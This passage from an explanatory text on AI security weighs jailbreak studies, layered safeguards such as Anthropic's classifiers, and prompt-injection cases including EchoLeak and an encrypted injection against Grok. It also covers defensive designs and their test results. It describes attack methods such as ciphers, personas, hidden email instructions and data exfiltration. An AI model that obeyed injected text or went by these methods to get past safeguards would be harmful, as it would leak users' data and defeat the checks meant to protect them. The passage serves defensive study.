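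The rate also depends on which requests are tested. It will be high if the model would answer most of them without a jailbreak, and low if they are all requests for help with the most obvious crimes. Repeated tries and lenient judges can also inflate the rate, as they did in the tests of automated attacks.

### One message or several

The rate also depends on how long the attacker can continue the conversation. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 prompts and replied once to each. The multi-turn test had 6,986 attacks in total, and the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, adopting a persona or escalating gradually.

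| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Attackers with several turns succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models look equally safe on the single-turn scores in the first column. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models, but its single-turn score would rank it among the weaker ones. The two Grok rows are the same model with one setting changed.

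The Nova result is odd because an attacker with several turns could open with the single-turn prompt, and so should do at least as well. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of turns, probably in the requests and in how they count attacks. The table shows that the ranking depends on the test, but the gap between the columns doesn't measure the effect of extra turns alone.

Sample size matters as well. For a rate *p* measured on *n* attacks, Conley and Chang use the usual 95% margin of error,

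± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error for GPT-5.4's single-turn rate is about 0.7 percentage points. The multi-turn test had only about 466 attacks per model, so its margin is nearly 4 points, and differences of two or three points between models mean little.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would have, so the rates they measured mostly reflect safety training, which is only one of the safeguards an attacker faces.

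### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 study included the providers' other safeguards. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes attacks on closed models through the companies' own APIs, where any filters would normally be running.

The researchers began with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of these can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by presenting it as a gap in a document for the model to fill. The other 44 strengthen or disguise an attack. They are 21 additions, such as a persona; 17 ways of transforming the text, such as ciphers; and six follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

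The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests from each domain. If it worked on at least half of the eight in a domain, they tried it on 24 new requests from that domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

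| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of a random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both sets used techniques from the same pool and did best in the same domains, so knowing which techniques tend to work was enough to produce the difference.

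Three automated judges, all based on a small OpenAI model, had to agree before a reply counted as a success. When checked against human labels on 600 replies, the judges wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, below the 75% FAR.AI required to count it. The true totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably higher. The labelled replies included no successes against Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the judges' miss rate for those models is unknown.

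The study has other limits. It excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which FAR.AI considers especially effective against well-defended models but too expensive to run on this scale. It tested models only in chat, without tools. The judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. The researchers also did not measure how often each model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first place.

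### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The average cost in the table is the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok, 63 finds at about $58 each imply

63 × $58 ≈ $3,700

of testing, or a little under $4 per combination. An attacker drawing from the same pool would need to try about 16 combinations, on average, to find one that works. For Gemini the total is about $5,000.

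In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, because it counts a jailbreak as universal if it passes in any one domain, and it reports none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Dividing by the number of finds doesn't work when there are none. Suppose a share *p* of all the combinations would jailbreak Claude Fable 5. The chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws is

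(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. So the test gives good evidence that fewer than three combinations in a thousand work. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, and the result is compatible with that many working jailbreaks in FAR.AI's own pool. It also provides no estimate for techniques outside the pool.

Appendix B of the report turns this into a price. It imagines a thrifty attacker who needs only one reliable jailbreak. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests, enough to be fairly sure that it is universal. The expected cost is

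cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *R*,

where *c* is the average price of one attempt and *s* is the share of combinations that pass the first test. The square brackets therefore contain the average number of attempts per combination. *N* is the number of combinations in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so *N*/*W* is how many the attacker has to work through. *R* is at least 1 and rises when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to stumble on than ten different ideas.

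By this method, a universal jailbreak of Grok costs between $102 (chemistry) and $206 (cyber). Simple division had given $24 for cyber. For Gemini, the cost ranges from $307 to $581, again excluding biology, where random search found nothing.

If no combination works, *W* is zero and the cost is infinite. In that case, Timm and colleagues replace *W* with −ln(1 − 0.95), or about 3, the same 3 as in the 3 in 1,000 above. It is roughly the largest expected number of successes that is still plausible when none are observed. The substitution gives their lower bound of $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

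The report's claim that an attacker would have to spend at least this much is too strong, because the formula gives an average and some attackers would succeed for less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have about a one in four chance of finding one in the first 100. The report also gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain where the test found no working combination, although the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. It seems best to treat the figure as the limit of what this test could detect. The ranking is more reliable, since it stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions.

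FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which developers should deploy safeguards good enough that no readily discoverable attack of these kinds works reliably. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it can be broken by attacks that other companies already stop.

### Why developers use several layers

The hope behind layered safeguards is that an attack which gets past one will fail at another. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated, then only

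0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same 10%, the second and third layers add nothing. A developer therefore wants layers that make different mistakes. FAR.AI recommends filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's hidden reasoning, probes on its internal calculations, and training that makes the model put the developer's instructions above the user's.

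FAR.AI's results give some evidence that filters help. When the researchers sent their biology requests without a jailbreak, the APIs for Grok and Gemini rejected more than 80% before the model produced text, but they rejected none of the cyber requests. Biology was also the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak of either model. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's API rejected under 3% of the chemical requests at that stage and its safeguards still withstood the attacks, so an early filter isn't the only way to stop them.

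### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detail about a layered system of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier placed around a Claude model. Both are trained using a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to allow and what to block. It might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

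A language model without safety training uses the list to write thousands of example requests and answers, both harmful and harmless. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the developers train the classifiers on the results. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is finished, because users see each word as the model produces it. At every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Towards the end of training, the score at token *t* is

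score(*t*) = the highest estimate at any token up to *t*.

The score can therefore never fall, which matches how the system works in practice: once it stops an answer, it can't take that back.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a classifier-protected prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One seemed to, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response.

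The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks, using questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%. People had not yet attacked this version, and the 3,000 hours often quoted with these figures were spent on the prototype.

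Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, reports on a week-long public challenge in February 2025 to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The 339 participants who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge in total. Successful methods included ciphers, role play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless code words.

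Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

Willison objected to the goal of the original test. A jailbreak that answers only some of the questions, he argued, would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs help with nearly every step of making a weapon. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step of a project had a 60% chance of success, a ten-step project would succeed with probability

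0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

This assumes that the steps are independent and that a partial answer is useless. Neither is likely to be true for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step, and Willison's objection is right in that case.

### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the first design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier never saw.

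The remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It is more expensive to run, so the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front to decide which exchanges need a closer look. In the final version, the first check is a probe, which costs almost nothing because the model has already done most of the work. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

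final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Pairing a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. This was expected, since the mistakes of a probe and a classifier overlapped less than those of two classifiers.

The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
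|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design clearly needs much less computation than the first. If the first still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the last would add less than 1%. The refusal rate fell less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the last design's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the researchers' rebuilt version of the first design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

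The evidence for better security is weaker because the counts are so small. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the one before it, testers would have expected 1.7 finds in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about half the time. No participant in Anthropic's programme found a universal jailbreak of either system, but outside experts broke the earlier one using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, fewer than participants spent on the 2025 challenge before breaking it.

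A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, and some users get more of them than others. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. Avoiding refusals of harmless requests is even harder in cybersecurity, as the complaints about Claude Fable 5's wide safety margin showed.

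### Retesting with attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) that this proves very little, because a real attacker will study the defence and change tactics. They retested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero.

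The researchers picked whichever method seemed most likely to beat each defence. Some attacks used gradients. In others, a language model learned from its scores which prompts worked, or a program repeatedly altered the most promising prompts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition with prize money.

| Type of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
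|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% once the attacker knew how it worked |

PIGuard did best of the 12. On a selection of tasks where the researchers compared people with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people as a group succeeded every time.

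These results are limited evidence against jailbreak safeguards. Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, and Constitutional Classifiers were not tested. The attackers also had almost unlimited computing power, and in the tests of detectors they could see the detector's confidence score, which a provider would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to find out whether a defence can be broken at all, and they leave the question of what resources that takes to later work.

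A test can show that a defence is broken but not that it is secure, so the best result a developer can report is that capable people tried hard to break it and failed. Anthropic's red-teaming meets this standard fairly well, since participants knew how the system was built and could change their approach as they went. FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't, because its attacks were fixed in advance. Passing it is therefore only modest evidence that a model is strong, though failing it is strong evidence of weakness.

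### Results from late 2025 and 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models, publishes results for each new release. Its safeguard tests include both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, and it reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. In early December 2026 its newest results were:

| Model | Report date | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
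| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are low rates for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. The rates also can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's results, because FAR.AI looked for one technique that works on most requests. A model can comply with one attempt in fifty even if no such technique works on it.

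Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In the one held from 16 to 27 November, participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Although few attempts succeeded, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) broke at least one model.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a model, which avoids having to define what counts as an attempt. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, of two models released six months apart, the one with stronger safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. This is a big improvement,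 though a specialist can still find one in less than a working day. The institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and it did the same to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Whether the gaps can be closed

Many researchers think no model will ever be fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that researchers had described this kind of attack on machine learning more than ten years earlier, and that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in use. The proof by NIST's Apostol Vassilev also supports this view.

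FAR.AI sounds far more optimistic. It says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". Its main evidence is Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developers had spent more than a year building up layers of safeguards. Grok is a smaller example. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, so the company had improved its safeguards in that domain, but the new version did no better in the other four.

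The two claims are compatible, because they concern different sets of attacks:

- Vassilev: for every set of safeguards, some attack gets through.
- FAR.AI: some set of safeguards stops every attack on this list.

The list does not cover every possible attack, so a developer can close all the gaps FAR.AI found and still have others. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor and plans to revise it as new attacks appear.

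They conflict only if "security" in FAR.AI's slogan means more than resistance to known attacks. There are also practical limits to FAR.AI's advice. FAR.AI tested only closed models, and anyone who downloads an open-weights model can run it without the classifiers. It also did not measure how many legitimate requests would be refused. Anthropic's figures suggest that this number can be very low for weapons, but its experience with Fable 5 suggests that it is much higher for cybersecurity.

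A determined expert will probably get through eventually, so a safeguard is useful largely because it delays the attack, giving the provider hours to notice the failed attempts, suspend the account and retrain the classifier. Anthropic deliberately did none of this during its public challenge, and FAR.AI's cost formula assumes that the attacker can keep sending requests until the money runs out.

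## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what the model reads

A jailbreaker types instructions into the chat. But many deployed models also read emails, web pages and documents, and the people who write those can plant instructions in them. This is one form of prompt injection, in which the model follows untrusted text as if it were an instruction.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a joke, and GPT-3 followed it. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection," after SQL injection. A translation app joins the developer's instruction and a stranger's text into one prompt, much as careless web developers had joined database commands and text from a form. That same week, a recruitment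 startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

### Who attacks whom

In those early cases the attacker wrote to the model directly, which is called direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts the instructions in something the model will read later, while it is working for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. The researchers found that text on a web page, even text invisible to the user, could control Bing Chat when the user had the page open and the chatbot read it from the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. They also warned that attackers could put instructions in emails that an assistant reads, or in website text that a user copies and pastes into a chat.

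Jailbreaks and indirect injections are easiest to tell apart by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, a user works against the rules of the provider or operator, while in an indirect injection, an outsider works against the user or the operator.

Some safeguards against jailbreaking help less against indirect injection. A provider can suspend a jailbreaker's account, but here the account belongs to the victim. Safety training also helps less, because the injected request may be harmless in itself. Forwarding a list of orders, for example, is a normal office task unless the wrong person asked for it, whereas instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them.

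Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking. A customer who talks the example assistant into revealing the company's lowest price gets past a rule by adding untrusted text to the company's prompt. Willison insisted in March 2024 that the two attacks are different. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection targets an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. Someone who uses role play to get forbidden answers from a bare model with no system prompt has only jailbroken it, because nobody has joined trusted and untrusted text.

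Many sources use these terms differently. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, list prompt injection as one jailbreaking strategy. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, instead treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, giving the DAN prompt as an example. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard references do the same: OWASP's list of the top risks for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Pillar, itself a security vendor, adds that other vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without saying which of these attacks they mean.

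### A malicious email to the bicycle company

Suppose the bicycle company lets the example assistant read mail sent to the support address and look up orders. An attacker sends what seems to be a complaint about a wheel. In one paragraph, the attacker asks the model to send the names and addresses of recent customers to an outside email address.

An employee then asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The gateway confirms that the employee has logged in, and the company's input classifier, which never sees the emails, passes the harmless request. The model treats the attacker's paragraph as part of its task and writes a call to the order database, then one to the email tool. The code carries out both calls because the assistant is allowed to read orders and send mail. The assistant also gives the employee a good summary of the mail.

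Every access check in this story worked as designed. The attacker had no permission to read the orders, but the assistant did. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. David C writes that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but considers language models "inherently confusable". The company can only limit how often the trick works and how much damage it does.

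Besides leaking data, an injection can plant a note in the assistant's memory or lead to stolen keys and altered software.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers showed that an attack much like this one worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, privately reported that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Ravia (2025) gives the group's account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

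"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to follow a link or approve anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot's answer then caused the victim's software to send data to the attacker. The attack got past a classifier trained to detect injections, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limiting which sites the page could contact. Injections in email are hard to detect because ordinary business emails are also full of instructions to their recipients.

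The attacker could have taken anything in Copilot's context window, including the conversation so far and any files or messages Copilot had retrieved. The window didn't contain everything the company stored, but the attacker could ask for the most sensitive item available.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711, and its entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) contains two severity scores. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US standards agency NIST rated it 7.5 (high). Both judged that the attack was easy, needed no account and exposed highly confidential data. Unlike NIST, Microsoft also judged that the attacker could alter some data and that the harm spread beyond the component with the flaw. Microsoft's view of the spread seems closer to what happens with a confused deputy, since the flaw was in Copilot but the stolen data came from mailboxes and file stores.

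Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything, and it became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation either. Victims would probably not have noticed an attack, because the email could tell Copilot not to mention it, so the evidence that none occurred comes mostly from Microsoft's own records. EchoLeak is still good evidence that such a theft was possible in a finished product with several safeguards.

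In a blog post, Willison blames a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The example assistant has all three through its order database, incoming mail and email tool. Removing any one would stop the theft of customers' addresses, but an injection might still get someone an undeserved refund.

### An encrypted prompt that fits both definitions

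*Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 2026), by the security company Adversa AI, describes Cryptographic Context Injection, a technique that works as a jailbreak on one chatbot and as an indirect injection on another. The attacker encrypts the instructions so that a filter that only reads text cannot recognize them. The model then decrypts them by running code in its sandbox, a closed-off environment for programs. According to Adversa, the model trusts the decrypted text more than it would trust the same words in a message or on a web page, because the text is the output of its own code.

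In an indirect injection against users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, the attacker put the encrypted text on a web page. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it leaked their name, rough location, subscription tier and every prompt they had written in that conversation.

Adversa's researchers, acting as users, submitted the encrypted text to Google's Gemini and got an answer about building an incendiary weapon, which Gemini normally refuses to give. That result makes the attack a jailbreak. The attack is also a direct prompt injection, because its method was to get Gemini to treat the user's text as trusted output from its own code.

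The chatbot's permissions determined what the attacker could obtain. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* explains that the data theft fails on Gemini because code running there cannot reach outside websites.

The label also affected which companies Adversa told. Adversa reported the Grok attack to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and Adversa could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. It did not report the Gemini attack to Google, whose reporting programme excludes jailbreaks. The attack's success rate on Gemini still fell sharply over the summer, and Adversa doesn't know why. Adversa withheld the working prompts, gave no success rates, and sells a product that it says stops the attack, so its claims about how well the technique works need independent checking.

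### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

In 2022, Willison first hoped for a remedy like the parameterised query, with instructions in one field and untrusted text in another, but he wasn't sure anyone could build it. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023, he thought separating the fields would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available.

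David C's December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre gives the fullest argument for this view. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or searches data, so a parameterised query only has to preserve a distinction that already exists. A language model has no such distinction. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, nothing built into the model makes it treat the two requests differently. Detecting attacks, marking untrusted text and training the model to ignore instructions in that text are attempts to add the missing distinction. They reduce the risk without removing it, and David C concludes that a company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

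David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, think the comparison is useful. They group prompt injection with SQL injection and two other old attacks, and point out that detecting malicious input solved none of the three, whereas changing the structure worked. They argue that nobody can make that change inside the model, so it has to be made in the software around it. David C recommends the same thing, so they disagree mainly about what developers will take from the comparison.

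Assistants also differ from databases because they often should do what an untrusted text asks, whereas a database should never run a customer's name from a web form as a command. When a customer emails the bicycle company to say "please send the returns label to my work address", the assistant should follow that instruction even though it comes from an outsider. It couldn't do so if instructions were perfectly separated from data. The assistant has to distinguish acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, which depends on who is asking and for what purpose.

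The argument shows only that training cannot guarantee protection, so training may still be useful. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers who adapted their injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the model resisted some attacks persistently. Even so, repeated attempts made a successful attack more likely, which does not happen with a parameterised query.

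### Designs that limit a tricked model

Developers can try to limit the consequences when a model obeys the wrong text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

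| Design | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Request the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
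| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text; the other reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the untrusted text | Change the text that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the removal |

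With a fixed plan, an assistant asked to summarize the employee's morning mail would commit to reading the mail and writing a summary. The attacker's paragraph could spoil the summary but could not add an order lookup or an outgoing email. If the employee had instead asked the assistant to look up orders and answer each customer, the plan would already contain both steps, and the attacker could try to get other people's addresses into a reply.

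Two further measures would help with that. The first, which David C reports from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to give a model that is processing someone's text only that person's privileges. While reading a customer's email, the assistant could look up that customer's orders and no others. The second is to track where each piece of data came from. In CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich, the model writes a program, and ordinary code labels every value with its source and who may see it. The code checks these labels before each tool call, so it could stop customers' addresses from going to a stranger even when the plan allows sending an email.

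All of these designs make the assistant less flexible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this. They consider it unlikely that an agent built to do any task can be reliably safe with current models. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers to keep secrets out of prompts where possible. The bicycle company could keep its lowest price out of the prompt by storing it in the payment software, which would reject any lower offer.

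### Test results from 2025 and 2026

The designs' own developers reported the first results, which looked very good. Narisetty and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks with injections planted in them, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks without a successful injection of the kinds it is meant to stop. The unprotected system completed 84%. Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

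These tests used fixed attacks. Earlier defences had also looked strong against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent again, using a small open-weights model, Qwen2.5-7B, and ran everything three times.

| Simulated application | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, Progent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, Progent |
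|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (mail and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

In banking, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. In the workspace application, it halved the number of completed tasks and prevented no attacks, since none worked there even without it. It also needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model per task.

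The researchers then tried an attack designed for Progent. A language model writes Progent's permissions and can widen them as the task proceeds, so the injected text presented the malicious action as a routine, already-approved step. This succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. The researchers suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may partly reflect a weak attack. They build security tools based on this kind of defense, but acknowledge that testing one attack on one weak model cannot settle whether it works.

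Results were much less favourable in *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark from October, which tested a version of Progent and a control modelled on CaMeL with five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, the attack success rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate without protection. The Progent version also reduced useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured this effect. Only Meta-SecAlign, a defence inside the model, made a measurable difference, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat it 96% of the time.

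INFUSE limits its negative result to its own adaptations of the two systems, which worked at the level of shell commands (typed commands that run programs). A single command can do almost anything, so it may be hard to write a rule that allows the useful ones and blocks the rest. Together, the tests suggest that a permission check can be very effective when the tools are narrow, like a bank transfer, but that just adding one to an agent with broad powers may achieve little.

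### Human approval

The company could also require an employee to approve each email. This would have stopped the theft of the customers' addresses if the employee had read the message. But suppose the assistant drafts 200 emails a day and an attacker gets one bad draft into the queue each month. With 20 working days in the month, the employee has to spot one message in 4,000, and approving all the others will have made approval feel like a formality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and Narisetty and colleagues add that attackers can try to persuade the approver.

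Approval is more useful when the system asks for it rarely and shows exactly what will happen. Adversa recommends asking before the system takes an irreversible action or sends data to a new destination, and showing the actual data instead of a template. The Grok attack disguised the stolen information as a decryption key, and a user who saw only the word "key" might well have agreed to send it. If no one is available to approve such an action, Adversa recommends that the system refuse it.

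Approval and permissions do little when the harm is in the text itself. For example, a rival could hide instructions in a product review that make the assistant tell customers a safe wheel is dangerous. The assistant would not have called any tool that someone could have blocked. Preventing this kind of attack is explicitly outside CaMeL's aims.

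## Persistence: attacks that outlast the conversation

Most jailbreaks end when the chat closes, because the model's weights have not changed and the next conversation starts with none of the attacker's text in its context window. An attack is persistent if its effect outlasts the conversation in which the attacker made it. To achieve this, the attacker must change something that later conversations will use, such as a saved note, a document, a settings file or the model itself.

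One way to judge how deep such a change goes is to ask what it survives.

| What the attacker changed | New chat | New model version | New password | Reinstalled software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Survives | Usually survives | Survives | Survives if the notes are on the provider's servers |
| Document in a retrieval store | Survives, but acts only when a search finds it | Usually survives | Survives | Survives unless someone wipes the store |
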